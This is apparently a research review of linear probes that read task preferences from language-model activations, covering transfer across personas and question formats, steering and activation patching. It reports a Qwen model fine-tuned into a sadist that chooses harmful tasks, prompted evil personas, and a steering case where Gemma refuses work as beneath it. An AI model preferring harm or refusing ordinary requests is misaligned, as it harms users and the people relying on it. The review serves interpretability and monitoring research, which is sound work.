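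### Conflicting wishes and single sentences

In a harder version, Gemma is told that it hates the subject of a task whose type it would otherwise tend to choose. For example, the prompt includes "You hate cheese" and the task is a maths problem about cheese. Over eight subjects, changes in the probe's score on the targeted tasks correlated at 0.86 with changes in Gemma's choices.

The author then wrote prompts in opposing pairs. In one pair, the first prompt makes the model love cheese and find maths boring, and the second does the reverse. Across 24 pairings of subject and task type, with two prompts for each, the correlation was 0.88. Both prompts in a pair mention the same subject and type of task, so a probe that detected only the overlap between prompt and task could not distinguish the two prompts.

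The 0.88 correlation includes tasks that match only one of the two wishes, such as maths problems that aren't about cheese, so it doesn't isolate the tasks where the model has to weigh one wish against the other. A separate correlation for tasks that match both wishes, such as maths problems about cheese, would measure that better.

The most fine-grained test changes one sentence in a ten-sentence biography. In one version the sentence expresses an interest, and in the other it expresses dislike of the same thing. The author compared the two versions for 20 interests with each of two characters, using 50 tasks that the probe had not seen in training. In 36 of the 40 comparisons, the probe ranked the task matching the interest first of the 50. In the other four, that task came second, behind a similar one. On Qwen, the matching task came first in 26 of 28 comparisons. Guessing would put it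 first about once in 50.

Both versions of the biography mention the interest, so the result depends on whether the biography describes it positively or negatively. The probe could still be detecting a descriptive feature, such as "this text is favourable to the subject of the task", rather than a valuation. Using characters whose prompts don't list the tasks they like helps distinguish the two.

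### From the Assistant to six other characters

Gilg and colleagues first measured the utilities of 15 prompted personas on 500 tasks. They grouped the personas by their utilities and picked from different groups to avoid testing near-copies of the Assistant. The final six are a mathematician, a slacker, a contrarian, a power-hungry strategist, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and an evil persona called Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty. Gemma has no separate place for a persona prompt, so the prompt comes before the task in the user's message, and the activations at the end of that message can carry information about both the persona and the task.

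For all six personas, the Assistant's probe predicted the persona's utilities better than the Assistant's own utilities did. Most strikingly, the evil persona's utilities correlate at −0.146 with the Assistant's utilities but at +0.243 with the probe's predictions. By the formula used for left-out topics, the Assistant's utilities would order about 45% of pairs as the evil persona does, and the probe about 58%. The probe is better than chance, but it explains only about 6% of the variance in the evil persona's utilities.

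The researchers also trained a probe on each of the other personas and tested every probe on every persona. In all 42 combinations of two different personas, the correlation was positive and higher than the utility-correlation baseline. The average correlation was about 0.44 and varied little between layers 25 and 53.

Transfer between personas was often better in one direction than the other, by 0.45 for the evil persona and the mathematician. Of all the probes, the slacker's predicted its own persona's utilities most accurately but transferred worst. The contrarian's probe transferred best, despite having the worst fit to its own persona. A probe that fits its training persona well may be relying on preferences peculiar to that persona, such as the slacker's dislike of effort.

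### How well could a fixed score do?

A fixed score, meaning one that depends on the task and ignores the persona, can beat the utility-correlation baseline by capturing only what two personas have in common. In the earlier example of this, the utilities of the two personas are

A = C + D and B = C + E

where C is the common part, and D and E are the personas' own, equally large parts. A and B correlate at 0.5, and C alone correlates with each at about 0.71.

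A probe that read only C would be worse than the real one, whose predictions correlate with the Assistant's utilities at about 0.87. But the example still works with the fixed score C + 0.27D, which correlates with A at 0.87 and with B at 0.68. This score would look like a good probe for the first persona that transfers well to the second, even though the persona prompt doesn't affect the score.

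The same reasoning gives a way to judge the real results. Let a be the correlation between a fixed score and the Assistant's utilities, and ρ the correlation between the Assistant's utilities and the new persona's. Call the part of the score that is unrelated to the Assistant's utilities its error, and let c be the correlation of that error with the new persona's utilities. Then

r(score, new utilities) = aρ + c√(1 − a²)

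If the errors are random, c is zero and the score can't beat a positive baseline. If the errors resemble the new persona's preferences, it can. Solving for c shows how close the resemblance would have to be:

| Preferences tested | Utility correlation (ρ) | Correlation with the probe's scores | c needed by a fixed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Evil persona | −0.146 | 0.243 | 0.74 |
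| Prompts about cheese, cats and so on | 0.11 | 0.63 | 1.05 |

A fixed score can't explain the last row, because no correlation can exceed 1. This assumes the probe predicts the default utilities of those tasks as well as it did on its test set. A fixed score could still explain the evil persona's result, but only if the probe's errors about the Assistant's utilities closely resembled the evil persona's utilities. That seems unlikely, so the result is fairly good evidence that the scores change. Results for personas that resemble the Assistant are much weaker evidence. For the persona whose utilities correlate most with the Assistant's, at about 0.45, a fixed score would need a c of only 0.12 to match the baseline.

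Gilg and colleagues tested whether the probe tracks only a general "task-goodness". They applied a probe trained on one persona to another persona, then removed from its predictions whatever the second persona's own utilities could explain. They argue that almost nothing should remain if the probe tracks only what the personas share. However, the remainder correlated with the training persona's utilities at 0.67.

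This argument fails in the example. Suppose a probe trained on A reads only C, the shared part, and researchers test it on B. After they remove what B explains, the score still correlates with A at 0.58, because B is a noisy measure of C and this step leaves some of C in the score. The control therefore doesn't rule out a fixed score.

The uncorrected figures from the same analysis suggest that the probe's predictions still reflect much of the preferences of the persona it was trained on. Across 30 pairs of personas other than the Assistant, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with that persona's utilities, but only 0.43 with those of the persona the model was playing.

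A more direct control would be to score the tasks without the persona prompt and correlate those scores with the persona's utilities. If they correlated as well as the scores with the prompt, the transfer would come from the tasks alone. Gilg and colleagues don't report this control in their transfer analysis. It would require no new model runs for the Assistant's probe, because they already have the activations without a persona prompt and the utilities with a persona prompt.

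Another of their results makes this control more important. The second direction they found in Gemma, after removing the first, failed on left-out topics but tracked the personas' utilities about as well as the first over 20 persona prompts, with median correlations of 0.55 and 0.58. So a direction can transfer across personas without transferring across topics, perhaps because the tasks' topics stay the same when the persona changes. A third direction did well on many personas, with an average of about 0.50, but fell to about 0.16 on prompts that reversed the usual preferences.

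### Harmful requests under the evil persona

Comparing scores for the same tasks avoids the problem with the baseline. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests, such as one for a phishing scam, and paired each with a harmless request on the same subject. They supplied a reply that fulfilled each request and read the probe at the end of the reply. Harmful conversations scored an average of 4.52 points lower than harmless ones without a persona prompt, but 1.15 points higher with the evil persona's prompt.

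A text encoder with a linear probe for the same utilities received the same conversations, and its gap shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 without reversing. The encoder's scores can reverse under other prompts, for example on true and false statements when the prompt demands lies, so it does respond to instructions. The drop of more than two thirds in its gap suggests that wording also explains some of the change in the scores from the language model's probe. Aura's prompt, which doesn't describe an evil character, narrowed the gap for the language model's probe without reversing it, so part of the narrowing may come from having any persona prompt.

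The gap clearly reversed only in Gemma after the reply. It narrowed but kept its sign in Qwen after the reply, and in both models at the end of the user's message.

This matters for the +0.243 correlation because Gilg and colleagues measured transfer at the end of the user's message, where the probe on average still scored harmful requests below their harmless counterparts. The evil persona has the opposite preference, since harmful requests were by far the same character's favourite topic in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*. The positive correlation therefore probably comes largely from other differences between tasks, some of which may be preferences that the evil persona shares with the Assistant. This is only an inference, because the pairs and the main set of tasks are different samples, but the control without the persona prompt would test it.

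The reversal after the reply also has more than one interpretation. By then, the model's context includes an answer that suits an evil character but not the Assistant. The probe could be measuring whether the reply fits the role, which isn't quite the same as how much the character likes the task.

Related work on the same model makes this plausible. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe to separate ethical from unethical answers to yes/no questions. After they told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with reversed answers, the probe scored the unethical answers as more ethical than the ethical ones. They suspect that a direction found this way may track the behaviour the model treats as correct in context, which normally coincides with ethical behaviour. A preference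 probe could reverse for the same reason, since the correct behaviour for a character is usually to choose what that character would like.

### The same character in two experiments

In the earlier write-up, the Assistant's probe transferred well to a practical Midwesterner (0.74) and an aesthete who finds maths repulsive (0.73), and less well to a villain (0.38). For a sadist named Damien Kross, the score was −0.16. The later paper calls the same character the evil persona and reports a score of +0.243.

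If the utilities of the sadist and the Assistant correlated about as they did in the later paper, a probe that repeated the Assistant's preferences with random errors would score about −0.13. The earlier result is what we would expect from such a probe. Between the two experiments, the researchers changed the number of training tasks, the layer, the token they read and the test tasks. No comparison isolates which change turned a failure into a modest success. Until one does, the evil persona is a weak basis for a general claim, even though it is the case where beating the baseline is most informative.

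A probe trained on the villain predicted the sadist's utilities at 0.68. The author took this as a sign that personas share some evaluative structure. But both characters enjoy harming people, so their utilities may be similar enough for a fixed score to do well. We would need the correlation between their utilities to judge the result.

### Personas trained into the weights

A developer can also create a persona by training the model further. The model can then be given exactly the same text before and after this training, because no prompt has to describe the character. If the probe's score for a task changes, the words of an instruction can't be the reason.

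The first write-up also reports tests of the probes on versions of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained to have particular characters. The probes consistently transferred better than the utility correlations would predict, but less well to characters that differed more from the Assistant. Gilg and colleagues also report transfer to these characters. This extends the result to another model and another way of creating personas, but a fixed score can beat the baseline here too.

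The result was much worse when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-122B to act as a sadist. They used 1,485 examples, half of them sadistic replies and half harmful medical or financial advice. The trained model chose the harmful task in 78% of the pairs that offered one and rarely refused. Its scores on general knowledge and maths stayed within about a point of the original model's. Its favourite topics were the Assistant's least favourite.

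On 1,207 tasks, the Assistant's probe did not usefully predict the sadist's utilities (correlation −0.10), and a probe trained on the sadist did not usefully predict the Assistant's (+0.05). Each probe did predict its own persona's utilities, with correlations of 0.94 for the Assistant and 0.71 for the sadist, so the sadist still had preferences that a linear probe could read.

Gilg and colleagues conclude that this kind of training may install preferences with a partly separate structure. But the experiment also differs from the successful ones in which model it used and how strongly the persona's preferences oppose the Assistant's. On Gemma, the first probe failed even when the sadist persona came only from a prompt. Testing the Assistant's probe on Qwen with a sadist prompt, but without the persona training, would help separate these causes.

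The probe's correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities is not necessarily a failure by the standard applied to the prompted personas. If the Assistant's and the sadist's utilities correlate at −0.5, the probe beats that baseline by 0.4, about as much as it does for the evil persona on Gemma. But it would still be almost useless for predicting what the sadist would choose, and a probe has to predict choices to be useful for monitoring a model.

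Training can also change the direction a model uses to represent something. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play historical figures and used probes to measure whether it represented the figures' outdated beliefs as true. Prompts and light training on in-character answers changed what the model said but had little effect on the probe scores. Training on harmful medical advice affected the scores more, as did a more thorough character training that starts from a written description of the character's outlook.

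Both of these also rotated the truth direction. The cosine between probes trained before and after the change was about 0.58 for the harmful advice and 0.40 for the thorough character training, compared with 0.82 for the light training. Half of the Qwen sadist's examples were harmful advice, so its preference direction may have rotated too. If so, the old probe would be measuring along an outdated direction.

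Rotation probably isn't the whole explanation, though. The Llama characters that the preference probes did transfer to were trained with the same thorough method. A low cosine doesn't rule out transfer either, since the probes for the seven personas on Gemma have an average cosine of only 0.09.

The published claims have become more cautious. In their conference abstract, Gilg and colleagues call the preference representation "largely shared across personas". In a later version of the paper, they conclude that "some preference information transfers across prompted personas" and list the Qwen sadist among the limitations. They also suggest that Gemma may compress different personas' preferences into a common space because it is smaller, while larger models keep them apart. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, since most of the persona tests can't distinguish shared preferences from a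 shared way of evaluating tasks.

### Training on several personas at once

Probes transfer better to a new persona when they are trained on more personas. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* tested each probe on a persona it had not been trained on, and kept the total at 2,000 training tasks regardless of the number of personas. The average correlation rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.67 with three and 0.71 with four.

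A fixed score would also improve with more training personas. In the example with the common part C, averaging the utilities of several personas keeps C and partly cancels their individual tastes. The average would correlate with a new persona's utilities at 0.50 for one training persona, 0.61 for three and 0.63 for four. The actual gain was larger, but the example arbitrarily gives C and individual tastes equal weight, so the larger gain doesn't show that the probe learned to follow the active persona.

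Researchers could train the probe on the same tasks under every persona. A maths problem would have a high target when the model plays the mathematician and a low one when it plays the aesthete. No fixed score for the problem could fit both targets, so the probe would have to use activations that change with the persona. It might still learn to recognise the training personas, so the test should use one with very different preferences, such as the sadist.

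Lampinen and colleagues tried something similar with a factuality probe, adding "opposite day" prompts to its training data so that its direction would no longer reverse when the model had to give false answers. The new direction stayed reliable under that prompt. But after longer role-play conversations, including one in which the model ends up describing itself as a god, it reversed for questions about the subject of the conversation, while scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same.

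## Does a direction found with one kind of question work for another?

The persona experiments changed the character but always asked the model to choose between two tasks. Researchers can also keep the character fixed and change the question, for example by training a probe on choices and applying it to ratings, or by finding a direction in value judgments and applying it to choices. A model's preferences often differ between formats, so a failure to transfer has two possible causes. The direction may no longer carry the right information, or it may still represent preferences that the new format doesn't elicit.

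### From choosing tasks to judging statements

Gilg and colleagues applied their task-choice probe to 500 true and 500 false statements from CREAK, a dataset of commonsense claims. They kept only statements that Gemma and Qwen both judged correctly three times out of three. In one version, the user asks the model to say the statement, and in the other, the statement is already in the model's reply as the answer to a question. In both, they read the probe at the end of the message containing the statement.

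The reported separation, measured as Cohen's d, was about 1.9 for Gemma and 1.27 for Qwen. Cohen's d is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If the scores in each group are normally distributed with the same spread, the probe ranks a random true statement and a random false one correctly with probability Φ(d/√2), which is 91% for Gemma and 82% for Qwen. The probe learned only from task choices, without truth labels.

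The change of format is smaller than it looks, though, because "Say this sentence" is still a request, and a model trained to be honest would presumably rather say true things. The researchers also compare the scores with whether the statements are true, not with the model's choices between them. To show that the probe predicts a new kind of choice, they would have to let the model pick which of two statements to say.

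The text encoder result weakens the evidence more, because the encoder separated true from false statements about as well as the preference vector did. The encoder never chose anything, so this separation can't show that the direction represents the model's own valuation. Perhaps text that resembles popular tasks also tends to resemble true claims, for instance because both are ordinary and harmless. Something learned from task choices does transfer to truth, but a good representation of the text would be enough to produce that transfer.

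A prompt that makes Gemma a compulsive liar reversed the gap between true and false statements in the scores at the end of the user's message, from a d of +1.9 to −1.84. A true statement then outscores a false one in only about 10% of pairs. The prompt's wording alone could cause this, since the encoder's scores also reversed when a prompt demanded lies. The result for harmful requests under the evil persona is better evidence of valuation, because the encoder's gap only shrank there.

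The same pattern holds for political opinions, which the researchers wrote as first-person statements based on survey questions. Partisan prompts reversed the probe's scores on Qwen and weakened them unevenly on Gemma. Without a persona prompt, the encoder again separated the two sides about as well as the probe did.

### From choices to ratings

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* tests whether the choice-trained direction affects ratings. Gemma rated 200 tasks one at a time, ten times each, in three response formats, while being steered. Steering means adding the direction to the model's activations as it runs, here at one of three places: the tokens of the task, the token that opens the model's turn, or the tokens of the reply.

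Steering on the task tokens had no noticeable effect. Steering at the start of the model's turn changed the ratings clearly and fairly steadily in two of the three formats, and steering during the reply had nearly the same effect. The ratings moved from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good".

A direction learned from comparisons can therefore influence answers to a question that involves no comparison. But in the same report, steering on the task tokens did shift pairwise choices, so the direction seems to act at different places in the two formats. Steering changes ratings only when applied where the model is about to write its answer or is already writing it. Steering there could make favourable words more likely without changing how the model values the task. Reversing the scale would help distinguish these two effects. If 10 meant "I would most like to avoid this", the rating should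 fall if steering made the model like the task more, but rise if steering just made high numbers more likely. The report describes a random-direction control for the pairwise experiment but none for the ratings.

Steering also can't show whether the probe predicts ratings. It could raise every rating by two points whether or not the tasks with high probe scores already had high ratings. The simplest test is to correlate the probe's scores with the model's unsteered ratings of the same tasks.

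Gilg and colleagues later gave more extreme examples. They asked Gemma to rate its willingness to do a task from 1 to 10. Steering moved the answer from 0 at one end of the steering range to 12 at the other, both off the scale. At the same positive strength that produced the 12, the model also refused work as beneath it, so its higher stated willingness did not mean it would do whatever the user asked.

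### One axis for "good" and "yes"

Lu, Song and Wang started with judgments and then moved on to choices. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, they gave 175 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", to Qwen2.5-14B. In one format the model answered A for support or B for oppose, and in the other it gave a rating from 0 to 9. They recorded the activations at the last token before the answer and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the activations varied most. This method uses no labels, although they had picked the statements so that the model supported about half of them. At layer 28 of 48, this direction, the Valence–Assent Axis, accounted for 26.3% of the variance and correlated at 0.892 with the model's decision.

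Both formats use the same statements, so the two resulting axes can be compared directly. They correlated at 0.761, with figures from 0.703 to 0.852 across the eight models tested. The researchers picked layers near the peak of this similarity, which slightly inflates the correlations. They did not measure how well an axis from one format predicts answers in the other, and it could predict them poorly even if the two axes point in similar directions.

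They did steer with the axis from the letter format, and this shifted the ratings too. But they had limited the steering strength to a range where both formats responded steadily, so some steady effect on the ratings was certain. Sentiment analysis is a fairer test because it wasn't used to set that range. The model labelled news headlines M for positive or N for negative, or rated them from 0 to 9, and steering moved the answers in both formats in all eight models. Because the labels were M and N, the effect can't be a simple pull towards the letter "A". When the model evaluated a controversial claim in free text, steering changed both its conclusion and its arguments.

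The study's closest test of preferences is a choice between two words. Steering shifted the choice between "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana". A direction taken from judgments can therefore influence choices, though these have no consequences and don't involve tasks or outcomes.

Lu, Song and Wang also looked for an axis of truth, using 100 claims about alphabetical order, such as "'a' comes before 'b'". They scored the activations for these claims on the truth axis and the judgment axis, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.995. The axes themselves correlated at only 0.640, an angle of about 50 degrees.

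Both figures can be right because the activations in a right-or-wrong task may vary mostly along one line. Suppose their standard deviation is 10 along the truth axis and 1 in every other direction. Scores along a line 50 degrees away would still correlate with scores on the truth axis at 0.99. Scores along a random direction in this model's 5,120 dimensions would typically correlate at only about 0.14. The axes therefore have a good deal in common, but they are less alike than a correlation of 0.995 suggests.

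In several models, the judgment axis tracks the answer the model is about to give more closely than it tracks the truth. Gemma-2-9B judged 51% of the alphabet claims correctly, about what guessing would give. Its axis perfectly separated the claims it called right from those it called wrong, with an AUC of 1.0, but the AUC for separating true claims from false ones was 0.71. (The AUC is the probability that a random item from one group scores above a random item from the other.) The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, was an exception, with an AUC of 0.94 for its own answers and 0.999 for the truth.

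An axis like this is an alternative explanation for transfer between formats. In most questionnaires, liking, approval and agreement all push the answer the same way. A model that likes a task will rate it highly, call it good and say yes when asked whether it would do it. In the experiments on Gemma, the task-choice probe separated true from false statements, and steering with it raised ratings. Both would happen if the probe overlapped with a general direction for approval, even if it contained nothing specific to wanting a task.

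Two facts count against the simplest version of this explanation, that the direction only represents a coming "yes". First, the task-choice probe reads a prompt that contains no yes-or-no question, so there is no coming "yes" to detect, although the model may already be preparing to accept or refuse the task. Second, steering strongly in the positive direction makes the model turn down tasks, which should not happen if the direction meant only "yes".

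Researchers could subtract the axis from the activations and retrain the preference probe, but if the probe still worked, that would not rule out approval as the explanation, because other directions may carry the same information. For example, *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) builds a direction for pleasantness from nine short stories and their paraphrases, and the direction alone sorts film reviews into positive and negative with an AUC of 0.832. On Qwen3-4B, a probe that uses all the activations reaches 0.909, and it still reaches 0.907 when retrained with the direction removed. Questions to which "yes" is an unfavourable answer, such as "Would you rather avoid this task?", would be more informative.

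### From emotion stories to preferences

A direction can also come from text that involves no choice or judgment by the model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across emotions to get one direction per emotion. They also removed components that vary in emotionally neutral text.

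They then measured the model's preferences over 64 activities. For all 4,032 ordered pairs, they asked the model which activity it would prefer and checked whether it gave answer A or B the higher probability. They summarised the results as Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. In a separate prompt, they asked "How would you feel about" each activity and recorded how strongly the words describing it activated each emotion direction. Activation of "blissful" correlated with the Elo ratings at 0.71, and activation of "hostile" at −0.74.

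Chance doesn't explain these striking examples, even though they were drawn from 171 candidates. With 64 activities, an unrelated direction would typically have a correlation of about 0.13, positive or negative, and even the strongest of 171 would rarely exceed 0.45. Here the format does change, from stories about fictional characters to the model's choices between activities.

A simpler explanation is that the directions track how pleasant an activity sounds. The activities range from kindness to fraud, so pleasantness alone would predict most assistants' choices fairly well. Correlations within a category, such as the unsafe activities, would show whether the directions also capture finer preferences. The researchers found no emotion directions specific to the Assistant, and the same directions applied to users and fictional characters. A direction's activation on an activity may therefore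 reflect how a person would feel about it.

Steering experiments suggest that the correlation is less likely to be incidental. Sofroniew and colleagues added an emotion direction to the model's activations at the words of half the activities and repeated the comparisons. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' Elo ratings by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Against an activity that was previously rated equal, a steered activity would then win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the size of the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with the original correlation between activation and preference. However, adding "blissful" might make the model read the activity as a more pleasant one without changing what the model likes.

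Outsiders can't compare a text encoder with Claude's activations, but they can make that comparison for open-weight models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) replicates the emotion directions in Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.76 for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is). The corresponding figure for Claude, based on human ratings of the emotions, was 0.81. Gemma represents valence in its early layers, while Apertus builds it up through the late ones. A transfer test that reads both models at the same relative depth could therefore find a difference unrelated to question format.

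Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, derived a direction from rewards. They trained models to move through a text maze in which one emoji earned a reward and another a penalty, then compared activations on paths that ended in the penalty with activations on other paths. Adding the resulting direction on unrelated tasks made the models refuse and backtrack more, use more negative words and report less confidence. It had the same effects in models without maze training, so the training probably used a direction that already existed. The direction overlapped little with the main valence axis of the emotion directions (cosine 0.12 for the full reward-to-penalty axis), although reward and penalty fell on the expected sides.

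Williams (2026) argues in *Do bots feel bad?* that directions like these could represent a preference, a judgment of value, a belief about how someone feels, or the feelings of a character the model is playing. These go together for most items, so a direction for any one of them would transfer to questions about the others. Items on which they differ would be more useful for telling which one a direction represents. For example, a model might choose to comfort a grieving user and judge this to be good, but still associate the conversation with sadness. An emotion direction and a preference direction should then give opposite scores.

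### Directions that change meaning during a conversation

The questions so far have come at or near the start of a conversation, but Lampinen and colleagues show that what comes before a question also matters. When role-play reversed their factuality direction, the model's answers changed too. Gemma answered 77.8% of questions about chakras correctly before a conversation on the subject, and none afterwards. Its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99% to 95%. As with the Valence–Assent Axis in the smaller models, the direction seems to follow the answer the model would give at that point in the conversation.

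The change can be quick. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the model took each side. Replaying a conversation written by another model had a similar effect. Science-fiction stories that the prompt clearly presented as stories changed the scores much less. The direction reversed in the 27- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma but hardly moved in the 4-billion one, so success on a small model may not carry over to a larger one.

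The effect of steering can also reverse. The researchers fitted another direction at the token just before the answer, to predict whether the answer would be "yes". Adding this direction made "yes" more likely in an empty conversation, but less likely on the questions about chakras after the chakra conversation. After a conversation about consciousness, it mostly kept its usual effect, so steering that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

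Lampinen and colleagues tested factuality and ethics but not preferences, and used only a few conversations because each needs its own set of questions. A preference probe's scores should change when playing a role changes what the model would choose. Researchers would have to measure the choices again at the same point in the conversation to tell such a change from a reversal of the direction's meaning. Earlier conversation could also confound a comparison of formats. If the model made choices at the start and gave ratings after twenty other questions, a difference between them might be due to the conversation and not the format.

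### The same experiences, compared and rated

Ren and colleagues (2026) come close to a full test in *AI Wellbeing*, because they measure utilities and ratings for the same items and also train probes. They placed transcripts of conversations, ranging from clerical work to users in distress, in a model's context as though it had taken part in them. According to Williams, they asked the model which of two such "experiences" had made it happier or less sad, and also asked it to rate how happy a single experience had made it, from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the two measures correlated at 0.47 on average, with closer agreement in more capable models.

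Linear probes on twelve open-weight models predicted 82.9% of the pairwise preferences, nearly matching the 84.6% predicted by the directly fitted utilities. The probes were trained on this format, and a probe can come this close by memorising if its test pairs reuse experiences from training. Testing transfer across formats means checking how well the same probes predict the ratings. On that test, a probe that exactly reproduced the pairwise utilities would score only about 0.47 on average. A higher score could mean that the probe had captured something common to both questions, or just that the pairwise utilities were noisy.

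### A test of every probe on every format

No published study appears to fit utilities to the same items under several formats and then test every probe on every format. Existing methods would be enough to do this. The experiment could use 2,000 tasks and outcomes and keep the same 400 out of training in every format, including all the items from some topics. With 400 test items, a correlation of 0.5 would have a margin of error of about 0.07.

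Five formats would cover the main differences:

- a forced choice between two items
- the same choice with "no preference" allowed
- a rating of one item
- a rating of how much the model would like to avoid the item
- for tasks, a choice that the model then carries out

The avoidance rating separates liking an item from saying "yes" or giving high numbers. Researchers would reverse its scores before fitting utilities, so that a higher number always means a more preferred item. Every question would start a new conversation. For the choices, researchers could use Chawla and colleagues' procedure, which varies the wording, order and labels. Mahajan and colleagues similarly use five templates per comparison, but always take the model's most likely answer. Repeating a question then gives the same answer, so researchers would need random sampling or different templates to measure noise.

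A transfer test measures different things depending on whether the model has read the question when researchers record its activations. If the prompt contains only the item, each probe gives that item the same score in every format, so the test shows whether one fixed score fits several sets of utilities. If the prompt also contains the question, the score can change with the format. Running both versions would show how much of the transfer depends on the model having read the question. The text encoder should receive the same two versions.

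The results form a matrix, with a row for the format that supplied the training utilities and a column for the format that supplies the test utilities. Each cell needs its own standard, because some formats are noisier than others. Let Rᵢ be the correlation between two independent measurements of the utilities under format i, and let rᵢⱼ be the correlation between the measured utilities under formats i and j. Assuming independent errors, a probe trained on format i and tested on format j has two benchmarks:

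ceiling = √Rⱼ

baseline = rᵢⱼ / √Rᵢ

The ceiling is the score a probe would get if it perfectly predicted the true utilities under the test format, and the baseline is the score it would get if it perfectly predicted those under its training format instead. The baseline is higher than the plain utility correlation because a probe trained on many items can average out some of the noise in its labels.

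Suppose repeated measurements correlate at 0.94 for forced choices, as they did for Gemma's task utilities, and at 0.60 for ratings, and that the two formats correlate at 0.47. The benchmarks are then:

| Training format | Tested on forced choice | Tested on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Ceiling 0.97 | Baseline 0.48, ceiling 0.77 |
| Ratings | Baseline 0.61, ceiling 0.97 | Ceiling 0.77 |

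A correlation of 0.60 would be well above the baseline and more than three quarters of the ceiling for a probe trained on choices and tested on ratings, but no better than repeating the ratings for a probe trained on ratings and tested on choices. As in the persona tests, a fixed score could also beat the baseline. The evidence would be stronger if the probe predicted the new utilities better after the model had read the new question, and if that improvement were larger than the text encoder's improvement from the same words.

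## Does the probe's direction take part in the choice?

A probe can predict a model's choices from information in the activations that the model doesn't use to make those choices. Similarly, a barometer needle predicts rain, but moving the needle doesn't change the weather. To test whether a direction affects the choices, researchers have to change the activations along it and see whether the choices change.

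Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, describe a direction that passes only the first test. In Qwen3-8B, this axis tracks whether the model's current approach is succeeding. They trained copies of the model to pick one word from a list. After this training, the preferred word scored highest on the axis in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. But when they added the axis to a word in the list of options, the model didn't pick that word more often. Adding a second axis, built from the same conversations, raised the rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. The first axis had predicted the preferred word in the model's own answer but not in the user's list, so a direction's role can also depend on the position in the text.

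### Boosting one task and lowering the other

The steering test for a preference vector uses the ordinary choice prompt with two tasks. While the model reads the prompt, researchers change the activations h at one layer:

- on the tokens of one task, h becomes h + c·m·v
- on the tokens of the other task, h becomes h − c·m·v

Here v is the preference vector scaled to length 1, m is the average length of the activations at that layer, and c is the strength. At c = 0.06, the change is 6% of the average length. The researchers present the two tasks in both orders, so that any tendency to choose the first one cancels out, and repeat the test with a random direction of the same length.

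The random direction shows whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, but one random direction may not be enough. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B between conflicting values such as honesty and wellbeing. Directions fitted to each pair of values moved a judge's score by 59.0 points on average and random ones by 3.2, but some individual random directions also caused large changes.

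The two write-ups of the task-choice experiments report very different effects on Gemma-3-27B:

| | First report | Later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Layer of the probe | 31 | 23 |
| Pairs | 300 borderline pairs | 150 pairs, balanced between harmful and harmless tasks |
| Strength | 3% | 6% |
| Effect | Probability of choosing a task shifts by about 17% | Probability of choosing the steered task goes from about 0.01 to 0.99 |
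| Random direction | −0.8% | No effect |

In the later range, 0.01 and 0.99 are the same result, because whenever one task is boosted, the other is lowered. Gemma chose the boosted task about 99% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect, so boosting nearly determined the choice. The effect in the first report is also real but much smaller. If its 17% is the full difference between boosting a task and lowering it, Gemma chose the boosted task about 58% of the time.

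The higher strength probably doesn't explain the difference, because the effect in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* was already at its peak at 3%. The choice of pairs may have contributed. A pair counted as borderline if Gemma chose each task between 20% and 80% of the time over both orders. If Gemma always takes the first task, it chooses each task 50% of the time, so the pair counts as borderline even though steering would have to overcome a strong bias toward the first task to change either answer. But the later set includes pairs of one harmful and one harmless task, where Gemma usually has a clear preference, and steering worked about as well on those.

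The layer is a more likely reason. Gilg and colleagues repeated the test at 20 layers and found that steering works between layers 17 and 26, is strongest at 23 and collapses above 35. Layer 31 is outside the effective range. Repeating the test on the original 300 pairs at layer 23 would show how much of the result the layer explains.

Gilg and colleagues also made some decisions after seeing results. They picked layer 23 using 50 pairs and strengths of up to 5%, then drew 150 pairs from the same pool of tasks. Two pairs appear in both samples, and 38 of the 150 contain at least one task from the first sample. They extended the range to 6% after seeing the results for the 150 pairs, so they call the extension exploratory. These decisions could make the endpoints somewhat more extreme, but they can't plausibly create an effect this large, since a random direction at the same strength has no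 effect.

Steering only one of the tasks had a weaker, uneven effect. When both tasks were harmless, lowering one always made Gemma choose the other, but boosting one made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma already values most harmless tasks highly, which leaves little room to raise their value. Their persona results support this, because boosting a harmless task had a considerably larger effect when Gemma played the evil persona, who dislikes such tasks.

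### From the tasks to the answer

Steering works best at layer 23, but the probe generalises best at layer 32. The difference makes sense if Gemma first evaluates each task at the task's own tokens and then collects the result at the end of the message. Steering the task tokens would have to happen before the result is collected, while a probe at the end of the message would work better afterwards.

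Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, supports this order of events. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma a pair of tasks, then gave it the same pair in reverse order and recorded the second run's activations at the marker that closes the user's message. They copied these into the first run and checked whether Gemma's answer changed. They tested all 4,950 pairs of 100 tasks, in both orders.

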